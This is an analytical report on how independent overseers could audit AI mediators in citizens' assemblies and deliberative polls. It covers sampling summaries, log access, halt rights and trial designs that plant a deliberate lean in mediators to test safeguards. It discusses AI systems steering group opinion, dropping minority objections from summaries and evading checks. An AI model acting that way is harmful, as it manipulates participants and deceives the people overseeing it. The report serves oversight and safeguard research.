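The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* sets out eleven principles drawn from a study of close to 300 citizens' assemblies and similar processes. The authority that commissions a process should have a separate team run it at arm's length, and that team should have the final say on how the process works. Depending on the context, a board whose members hold different views on the issue should oversee the team. Organisers should publish the agendas, briefing documents and evidence, and disclose who funded the process.

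For the bus lane assembly, the council would pay, an independent team would choose the speakers, and a board that includes both shopkeepers and bus users would check the choice. Deliberative polls use trained moderators, and an advisory group with members from opposing sides usually reviews the briefing materials.

Outside evaluators are another check. Under the OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes*, evaluators are independent if they have no conflict of interest on the policy issue, had no part in designing or running the process, and do not answer to those who did. The OECD calls independent evaluation the gold standard, especially for processes of four days or more, but only 7% of the processes it reviewed in 2020 had one. In 67% of cases, the evaluation consisted of members' own reports. The charity study suggests that members' ratings are a poor guide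 to steering, so the most common kind of evaluation is badly suited to detecting steering by an AI mediator.

Who pays the evaluators also matters. For Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, the prime minister's department paid for the evaluation, but the Irish Research Council ran the competition to choose the researchers. Scottish Government Social Research, which is part of the government, funded the evaluation of Scotland's assembly, so more depended on the evaluators' integrity.

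The OECD's standards only partly cover software. Under its evaluation guidelines, any formula for counting votes or preferences should be explicit, and outsiders should be able to audit the results. The Habermas Machine's counting rule could meet this standard, but nobody can write out what its language models do as a formula.

### What the overseer needs

An overseer of an AI mediator would take over the existing tasks and add several new ones.

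| Stage | Existing oversight | Additions for an AI mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event | Review the question, speakers and briefing materials | Approve the model version and prompts after a trial run |
| During the event | Observe small groups and listen to recordings | Read the logs, compare a sample of summaries with transcripts, and halt the AI or discard its output if necessary |
| After the event | Survey and interview members, then report | Publish the errors found, the changes to prompts and every decision to halt or discard |

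Before approving a mediator, the overseer should give it notes from an invented discussion and read what it produces. Reading the prompts is not enough, because three models that received the same sentence in the charity study behaved very differently. Approval should also cover one fixed version. Otherwise a vendor who repairs a fault between sessions could change how the mediator treats minority views without anyone outside the company knowing.

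Giving an outside overseer access to the mediator's logs conflicts with members' privacy. The OECD wants small-group discussions to stay private, but it also wants evaluators to have recordings and controlled access to the groups. The same compromise would work for the logs if the overseer signs a confidentiality agreement and publishes only totals and anonymous examples.

The power to halt the AI is useful only if people can take over its work. Suppose the overseer discovers that the AI's summaries have been dropping objections. If no facilitator took notes, stopping the AI would leave members without a summary before they vote, so the overseer would be under pressure to let it continue. Organisers should therefore have someone at each table keep brief notes throughout.

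Discarding a summary that members have already read also achieves little, because they will remember it. The check has to happen before they read it. Facilitators at the assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette reviewed each day's summaries at this stage, but they were part of the process themselves.

An overseer who can discard summaries can also steer the deliberation. Someone who dislikes a bus lane could throw out every summary that makes it look popular and accept the next version. The OECD's criteria for a free decision rule out intrusions by experts and steering group members, and overseers warrant the same caution. Organisers can limit the danger by listing in advance the permitted grounds for discarding a summary, such as an invented claim or a missing objection. The overseer should give a written reason for each rejection, keep the discarded text in the log, and never write the replacement.

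### How much would a person have to read?

Suppose 15 tables each hold four one-hour discussions and the AI summarises each one, which makes 60 summaries. At 130 words a minute, an hour of talk produces a 7,800-word transcript, which takes a little over half an hour to read. If six of the 60 summaries leave out a serious objection, a random sample of ten will include at least one of the six 68% of the time. A sample of twenty will include one 92% of the time, but reading the transcripts would take nearly 11 hours. An overseer who has only Saturday evening needs several readers or a smaller sample.

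These percentages assume that the reader spots every omission. If the reader notices only half, the chance that a sample of ten exposes the problem falls from 68% to about 41%. The overseer should choose the sample after the AI has written the summaries, so that nobody can take special care over the ones that will be checked.

Checking a larger event takes little extra reading. If one summary in ten is faulty, a random sample of 29 has about a 95% chance of including a faulty one, whether the event produced 300 summaries or 30,000. If only one in a hundred is faulty, the same chance requires a sample of about 300 at a very large event.

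Sampling works when there are many short summaries to choose from, but it is much less useful when an AI condenses everyone's views into one text. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people already find it hard to check whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions rests on invented ones. They suggest breaking the work into pieces small enough for a person to check, which is one purpose of their plan for virtual tables.

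One proposed check is to have a second AI critique the text. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. But a second model may overlook the same flaws as the first. Its critiques can direct a human reader to suspicious passages, but the reader should not assume the text is sound if the AI finds no flaws.

In a deliberative poll, the overseer would read a sample of transcripts to see what the automated moderator did, because the poll produces no group statement to compare with the discussion. A single transcript might show that the moderator cut somebody off, but not whether it had moved opinion across the whole poll.

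### What counts as good facilitation?

An overseer also needs a standard to judge the mediator by. The OECD's criteria ask for facilitation that is neutral on the issue, but Alnemr and Niemeyer argue in *Online Deliberation with the Neutral, Unbiased and Artificial Facilitator* that neither human nor artificial facilitators can be neutral. They discuss Sophie, an AI facilitator that other researchers had used to improve the exchange of arguments online.

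A more practical difficulty is that competent facilitators can aim at different things, as a comparison in the German city of Magdeburg illustrates. Researchers split 17 residents into three groups and gave each group three hours to discuss how to make the city centre more pedestrian-friendly. One group had no facilitator. In the second, a professional facilitator mixed plenary discussion with work in pairs and alone, and had people telephone acquaintances who might think differently. The third used dynamic facilitation, in which participants speak one at a time to the facilitator, who writes their points on flipcharts for solutions, concerns, information and questions. The table gives some of the average scores from a questionnaire that participants answered afterwards, where higher means more.

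| Measure | No facilitator | Mixed methods | Dynamic facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Willingness to work with others to shape the city | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| How different the perspectives in the discussion were | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Learned new things | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

An overseer who valued cohesion would prefer the second group, and one who wanted the full range of views expressed would prefer the third. Satisfaction was similar in both. The groups were tiny and contained different people, so the scores cannot establish the effects of either method. They do show that "well facilitated" is too vague an instruction for an overseer. All three groups would have broken even a rule about equal speaking time, because participants' shares of the talking were similarly uneven in each, and the two quietest participants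 in each group were women.

Whether an AI mediator's behaviour is a fault depends on the aim of the discussion. Repeating one person's unusual proposal helps when participants are mapping their disagreements, but it may pull everyone towards that proposal when they are settling on a figure.

A usable standard for the mediator describes conduct that a reader can check in a transcript. It might require the mediator to restate every proposal or none, ask each side for reasons equally often, label its own ideas, and keep every objection that a member has not withdrawn. Organisers should publish the standard before the event and say which stages are for opening up the discussion and which are for narrowing it.

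### Candidates for the job

| Candidate | Relevant skill | Missing skill | Threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning authority | Writes and enforces the contract | Often has no technical staff | Has a stake in what the assembly recommends |
| Facilitators | Know what members said | Rarely trained to read software logs | Work for the organiser, and the AI may replace them |
| Academics | Experienced in evaluation | May not know the vendor's system | May have helped to build the tool, or need the vendor's cooperation for later research |
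| Professional auditor | Experienced with software and records | May know little about deliberation | Depends on clients for future work |
| Panel of residents chosen by lot | Can judge whether a text is clear and fair to ordinary readers | Needs training and expert help | Has few ties to organiser or vendor, but may rely on experts they choose |

The commissioning authority is the worst choice to judge the mediator, but only it can put access to logs and the right to halt the AI into the contract. However, according to Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, public bodies with few technical staff write loose specifications, vendors interpret them liberally, and officials routinely waive their audit rights or use them badly. Weinberg names no contract in which this happened, so it is unclear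 from the article how common the pattern is.

No candidate has all the necessary skills and full independence, but a small team could cover the gaps. A researcher who knows deliberation could work with a technical auditor, and a research council or similar body could appoint both, as in Ireland. They would advise the board of people with opposing views, which would decide whether to halt the AI. Facilitators would report problems to the team but not judge the summaries they had helped to correct.

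Members can also help with the checking. Healthy Democracy, an organisation that runs such processes, has let a small committee of members design their own evaluation, and they chose daily feedback forms and a long survey. A daily form could ask whether the summary left out anything members had said, which would give the overseer a reason to read that table's transcript first. The OECD advises commissioning evaluators while a process is still being designed. This timing is essential for an AI mediator because the overseer has to approve the prompts.

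### Who tests the mediators now?

Developers have produced much of the evidence on AI mediators. Google DeepMind researchers led the building and testing of the Habermas Machine. All five researchers behind the charity study also work there, and Gemini, the model they tested most, is the company's own. Fishkin, who created the deliberative poll, helped evaluate the automated moderator on Stanford's platform.

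This does not mean their results are wrong. Parisi and colleagues published findings that reflect poorly on their own company's model, against its marketing interest. They also urge anyone who uses such systems to audit the outcomes rather than rely on user satisfaction.

A developer's interests may have more effect on which comparisons get made. The Habermas Machine's developers compared it with untrained human mediators. Parisi and colleagues left out human facilitators because, they argue, professionals rarely run five-minute meetings and would cost too much. Both choices are defensible in a first experiment, but a public body deciding whether to replace its facilitators needs a comparison with professionals. An evaluator working for that body would have had more reason to pay for one.

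No outside team appears to have replicated either study with new participants. Tessler and colleagues describe the test on a representative UK sample as a replication, but the developers ran it themselves. Outsiders have mostly examined the Habermas Machine in theory or simulation. The theoretical objections Zaghouani discusses would remain even if a replication confirmed the results.

The developers have published their questions and data, so outsiders can recalculate the original results. That could expose a mistake in the analysis but not a bias in the design of the experiments. Repeating the experiments exactly would require the specially trained Chinchilla models, which DeepMind has not released. A team could build a similar system on a current model, and a public body would probably learn more from that, since it would be testing a system it could buy.

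### Should organisers wait for better oversight?

Two articles from 2026 appear to give opposite answers. In the position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI developers should build tools for public deliberation now. They say that assemblies reach a tiny share of the population, and that most people who discuss politics online do so on platforms that profit from outrage. Moderating or summarising for one more participant takes some computing but almost no staff time, and the price of computing for a given quality has been falling about tenfold a year.

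However, they claim only that components of AI-assisted deliberation "can work in carefully designed settings", not that these work reliably wherever organisers use them. They want AI kept at arm's length from formal decisions, and they prefer systems that find agreement among people's own statements to systems that write the consensus themselves. By that standard, an automated moderator is easier to defend than an AI that drafts an assembly's recommendations. They are not disinterested, since Pei and others wrote an earlier paper about Deliberation.io, one of the platforms they praise.

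Weinberg accepts that AI could bring many more people into deliberation, but thinks public institutions lack the staff, procurement rules, audit capacity and laws to govern it. He points out that election technology has international monitoring norms, while AI for deliberation has no established standard or certification scheme. He wants public money to go first into standards, trained officials and open-source platforms. His most specific proposal is an independent test of whether a tool preserves dissenting and rare contributions as well as human summarisers do. Tools that fail would be barred from public use.

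The two sides agree that people must oversee the AI and that summaries tend to lose minority views. They disagree about what to do first, which depends partly on whether larger events need more oversight than organisers can provide. The sampling figures support Enríquez and colleagues on common faults, which about 16 hours of reading would probably reveal in an event of any size, but they support Weinberg on rarer faults, including those that affect only a small minority. Sampling doesn't help with either kind if the contract denies the overseer access.

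The choice is easier for a single assembly than for a whole country. An organiser who can't find anyone to check the AI's drafts before members read them can still use AI for translation and transcription and have people write the summaries.

### Has anyone tested oversight itself?

Researchers have shown that moderators can change what groups decide, which is a reason to want oversight but does not show that oversight works. No published experiment appears to have compared groups with and without an independent overseer for their mediator. The experiment by Saunders and colleagues comes closest, because it measured whether people could find flaws in AI summaries, but its reviewers did not have to decide during an event whether to stop the software while members and officials waited.

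Existing assemblies provide little evidence of whether oversight boards work. Few have had an independent evaluation, and evaluators mostly judge the quality of the process, not what would have happened without the board. If a board approved every prompt and reported no problems, readers could not tell whether the mediator was sound or the board had missed its faults.

Organisers can test how well their overseer spots omissions before the event. Someone outside the review team could take 20 accurate summaries of a practice discussion, remove an objection from five of them and shuffle the pile. If the overseer finds only one of the five, or also flags half of the accurate summaries, organisers need to provide more time or better tools, or choose a different overseer.

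## How could a trial show that a safeguard works?

Researchers can test whether an overseer spots faults by deleting objections from accurate summaries. Testing the other safeguards requires a faulty mediator, so researchers can instruct some AI mediators to favour a particular outcome, then measure how far groups move towards it with and without a safeguard.

### A mediator with a known lean

Researchers would randomly assign groups to have no AI, an AI mediator without the safeguard, or the same mediator with the safeguard. They would also randomly assign each mediator to lean towards a proposal, lean against it or stay neutral. Participants would agree beforehand to join a study of this kind, and afterwards the researchers would tell each group what its mediator had done.

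Suppose the groups discuss the bus lane, and support ends at 50% in the groups without an AI. The table gives invented results for the other groups.

| Groups | Mediator leans towards the lane | Neutral mediator | Mediator leans against the lane | Gap between the two leans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without the safeguard | 60% | 52% | 40% | 20 points |
| AI with the safeguard | 54% | 51% | 46% | 8 points |

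The safeguard works if it shrinks the gap in support between the two leans. Here it cuts the gap from 20 points to 8. The gap is a better measure than support under one lean, because a safeguard can also change opinion without reducing steering. If it adds an hour of discussion that persuades people to support the lane, support rises equally under both leans and the gap stays the same.

The difference between 52% with the neutral mediator and 50% without an AI would suggest an influence that nobody introduced deliberately. The trial also has to check whether a neutral mediator still helps once the safeguard is in place. If members ignored every summary, for example, the summaries couldn't steer them, but the mediator would also be useless to them.

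### Earlier experiments with planted leans

Spada and Vreeland used this method at Yale with human moderators. Other researchers have since used it with AI systems that help one person at a time. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue one side, and both their posts and their later survey answers moved towards that side.

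Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans to divide a city's leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each then discussed the plan with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot and revised it. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

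In a separate task on little-known policies, members of both parties who used the neutral chatbot unexpectedly moved in a liberal direction on the policies that liberals usually support. Fisher and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they could not separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of thinking about an unfamiliar policy for a few minutes.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) came closest to the full design. Participants sorted images of fictional tissue samples, some with help from an AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. In the third experiment, 81 people had the AI and a warning about errors, 84 had the AI without the warning, and 78 had the warning but no AI. The warning gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more errors than those without it. Without the unassisted group,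 the trial would have shown only that the warning helped.

All these people worked alone, with nobody else to object to what the AI wrote. No published trial appears to have deliberately biased a group's AI mediator and then tested a safeguard against that bias, though one may be under way.

### Setting the strength of the lean

Researchers can deliberately bias a model by changing its system prompt. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine language models to improve social media posts while preserving their meaning. The rewritten posts still shifted in consistent directions, for example towards gun control. When the researchers added political viewpoints to the system prompt, the shift changed predictably. A shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the added viewpoint became more conservative.

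The researchers should check the mediator's lean on the task it will perform. Before anyone takes part, they can have it summarise invented discussions and measure the slant of the summaries. Fisher and colleagues used a political questionnaire, which is a weaker check because Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between a model's stated opinions and the direction in which it shifts other people's texts. On atheism, the stated opinions and the shift went in opposite directions.

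A trial needs fewer groups to detect a strong slant in an AI mediator, but participants are more likely to notice it. A safeguard that stops a strong slant may do nothing against a subtle one, so a trial should include at least two strengths of slant.

A short trial can also understate a lean that builds up over time. In the mathematical model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, people on a social network repeatedly update their opinions after reading one another's messages, which an AI has altered. In a simplified version, suppose everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI shifts each message a tenth of the way towards 80. Each person's new opinion is 20% their starting view and 80% what they read. The first altered messages express an opinion of 53, so people move to 52.4. After many rounds they settle at about 58.6, more than three times as far from their starting point as after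 the first round. Assembly members are not a social network, but they do read successive summaries over several weekends, and a five-minute experiment would miss any similar build-up.

### Four separate measurements

Parisi and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure outcomes, the conduct of the discussion and participants' perceptions separately, because the facilitators in their charity study changed some of these without changing others. A trial of safeguards needs four measurements.

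| What to measure | How | What it can miss on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Final vote or allocation, and how closely members agree | Groups may agree just as closely on a different outcome |
| Its direction | Movement towards the planted lean on each question | Harm to the discussion that leaves the result unchanged |
| Who spoke | Turns and words for each member and for the mediator | A member who speaks often but whom the others ignore |
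| How people felt | Private questions on satisfaction, feeling heard and suspected bias | Steering by a mediator that people like |

An intervention can improve one outcome and worsen another, as a small experiment shows. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes 24 groups in which three senior members and one junior member made business decisions. In some groups, an AI posted arguments against the emerging majority, which improved the atmosphere and satisfaction. In others, it presented the junior member's views as its own. Participation rose, but junior members felt less safe and less satisfied, partly because the seniors discounted messages from an AI. Groups followed the seniors' preference in 80% of decisions across all conditions. With so few groups, the experiment could not rule out a modest effect on decisions.

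Asking people whether they noticed a bias is useful but not enough to show that a safeguard works. In experiments by Fisher and colleagues, about 54% of people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and their views moved about as much as those of people who didn't. That comparison had a small sample and was not randomised.

### How many groups would it take?

Parisi and colleagues calculated their sample size with a standard formula for a paired comparison, in which every group goes through both conditions:

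G = ((z for significance + z for power) / d)²

G is the number of groups. The first z depends on how strict the significance test is, and it rises when researchers make several comparisons. The second z is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The standardised effect, d, is the average difference between conditions divided by the standard deviation of the difference across groups.

| Study | Comparisons | z for significance | d | Groups needed | Groups that finished |
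|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity study, comparing three models | 3 | 2.394 | 0.35 | 86 | 68 |
| Charity study, comparing two styles with no facilitator | 2 | 2.241 | 0.19 | 264 | 225 |
| One assembly with 12 tables | 1 | 1.960 | 0.81 | 12 | 12 |

The charity study fell short because the researchers excluded every group that lost a member. With the remaining groups, the study could reliably detect effects of about 0.39 and 0.21. A team that expects to lose 15% of its groups would need to recruit about 310 to finish with 264.

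An assembly of 100 people at 12 tables could detect only a very large effect, a d of 0.81, if each table discussed two questions, one with the safeguard and one without. The formula is slightly optimistic for so few tables, and a more exact calculation gives a d of nearly 0.9. If the difference between a table's results with and without the safeguard typically varies by 15 percentage points, a d of 0.81 is a difference of 12 points, and a d of 0.19 is about 3 points. If organisers instead gave the safeguard to six tables and not to the other six, they could detect only a d of about 1.6 or more.

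The planted-lean trial needs more groups than a simple comparison because it compares two gaps. This involves four averages (two leans, with and without the safeguard), each affected by chance. Each of the four conditions needs 4 × ((1.960 + 0.842) / d)² groups, where d is the reduction in the gap divided by the standard deviation of results across groups.

In the bus lane example, the safeguard shrinks the gap by 12 points. If the standard deviation between groups is 15 points, d is 0.8 and each set needs 50 groups, or 200 in all. About 20 groups would be enough to show that the lean itself has an effect. If the lean were half as strong and the safeguard removed the same proportion of it, the trial would need nearly 800 groups. With five people in each, that is almost 4,000 participants, fewer than the 5,734 in the Habermas Machine experiments. These totals don't include groups with a neutral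 mediator or no mediator.

### Pooling results from several assemblies

No single assembly has enough tables, so organisers would have to combine results from several. It would take eight assemblies of 12 tables to reach 86 paired comparisons, and 22 to reach 264.

Researchers should compare tables within each assembly first and then average the differences. Otherwise a safeguard might look effective only because the assemblies that used it had easier questions. Organisers also need to agree in advance on the safeguard's exact form and the measurements, and then report every assembly, including those that showed no effect. Combining only the encouraging results would exaggerate the effect.

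Members of an assembly hear the same experts and meet in plenary, so a shift in opinion at one table can spread to others and make the trial conditions look more alike than they were. Organisers can reduce this problem by recording members' private votes at each table before the plenary.

Some safeguards, such as publishing the system prompt or appointing an overseer, apply to a whole assembly at once, so all 12 tables together count as one observation. Detecting even a large effect (d = 0.8) would take about 50 assemblies, 25 with the safeguard and 25 without. Deliberative polls have the same problem, although a large online poll has far more small groups for testing safeguards that can vary from group to group.

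### Comparing AI influence with past deliberative polls

Researchers who don't deliberately introduce a bias need another standard for judging which way opinion should move. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used the results of past deliberative polls, taking 65 policy proposals from four polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered subjects including taxes, climate policy, voting rules and how AI chatbots should behave.

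They then recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed their assigned policy topic with the model, and a quarter talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in rating with the average change in the original poll.

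The two sets of changes were positively associated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). There was no significant association among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the topic seems to have mattered. The benchmark gives an independent reference for questions with no established correct answer, and people can accept it without first agreeing on the right policy. If a model moved opinion in the opposite direction from a poll, it would deserve a closer look.

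A chatbot's results can agree with those of past polls even if it steers participants. Suppose the polls changed average support for three spending proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and a chatbot changed it by +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, but the chatbot moved support for each proposal half a point further towards spending. A strong lean on two or three of the 65 proposals could also go unnoticed in the overall association.

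The polls are also subject to influence. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts choose what goes into the briefing materials. If an automated moderator ran any of the original discussions, a model with the same bias would score well on the benchmark. Opinions also change, and the researchers left out topics such as immigration because the facts had changed since the polls.

Two methods can shift opinions in the same direction and still differ in other effects. The original polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations left it almost unchanged. Participants in these conversations each talked to a chatbot alone, so the results provide little evidence about an AI that summarises a group's discussion. An obvious next step would be to deliberately bias one of the models and test whether the benchmark detects it.

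Another benchmark, also called *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026), tests groups of AI models that deliberate with one another to answer questions. It measures the quality of the models' answers, not any influence on people.

### Testing safeguards together

Organisers would probably use several safeguards at once, and these may help or hinder one another. Links to sources could make a right to amend more effective, because members could see which clauses had no support. Competing summaries could weaken a human-only phase by taking up discussion time.

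Researchers can test two safeguards in one trial by giving a quarter of the groups both, a quarter neither, a quarter only the first and a quarter only the second. Every group then contributes to the estimate for each safeguard, so the 200 groups in the bus lane example could test two safeguards. This works only if neither safeguard changes the effect of the other. The trial would need four times as many groups to detect whether one safeguard changes the other's effect by 12 points.

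Six safeguards can be combined in 64 ways, too many to compare individually. It is more practical to first compare all six together with no safeguards. If the full set works, researchers can remove one safeguard at a time and see whether the gap between the two leans grows again.

### Planting a lean in a real assembly

An organiser who introduced bias into a real assembly to test a safeguard would be knowingly distorting advice to a government. Spada and Vreeland did use biased moderators before a binding vote, with approval from Yale's ethics committee and without the students' knowledge. They had moderators push in opposite directions so that the effects would cancel out, and report that the final result did not change.

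Moderators with opposite leans cancel each other out only roughly. In the vote on papers, moderators who backed the long paper moved votes 6.5 points further than those who backed the short papers. If each kind of moderator, including the neutral ones, led a third of the groups, the net shift was about 2 points towards the long paper. The vote was too lopsided for this to change the result, but a similar shift could have decided the outcome in an assembly such as Snohomish County's, where one proposal fell a single vote short.

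Telling participants afterwards that the AI was deliberately biased may not undo its influence. Fisher and colleagues chose relatively neutral topics, explained the deception at the end and let participants withdraw, which nobody did, but they acknowledge that there could be some lasting effect. In an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. Assembly members who learned after their vote that the AI had been deliberately biased would at least need the chance to vote again.

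Mock assemblies avoid most of these problems. Researchers could select residents by lot, pay them and tell them that no government will act on the result. Everyone would first read the same notice that some mediators favour a side. The notice would probably make people harder to steer, as warnings did in Orchinik and Rand's experiment, so the trial would need more groups. But the comparison would stay fair because every group would read it.

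Software for small online trials already exists. Alsobay and colleagues released an open-source platform for experiments on groups with an AI, and the charity study and the reflection experiment by Li and colleagues both ran on another platform, Deliberate Lab. Li and colleagues also used people's initial answers to put at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy in each group. A planted-lean trial could do the same, because a mediator has little to change in groups that already agree, as many did in the charity study.

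Organisers can still run useful trials in real assemblies by randomly assigning safeguards to tables that all have a neutral mediator. This would show whether the safeguards are workable and whether results differ from those at tables without an AI. With members' consent, organisers can also make the mediator favour one side in a practice session, on a question the assembly will not decide, and explain what they did before the real work begins.
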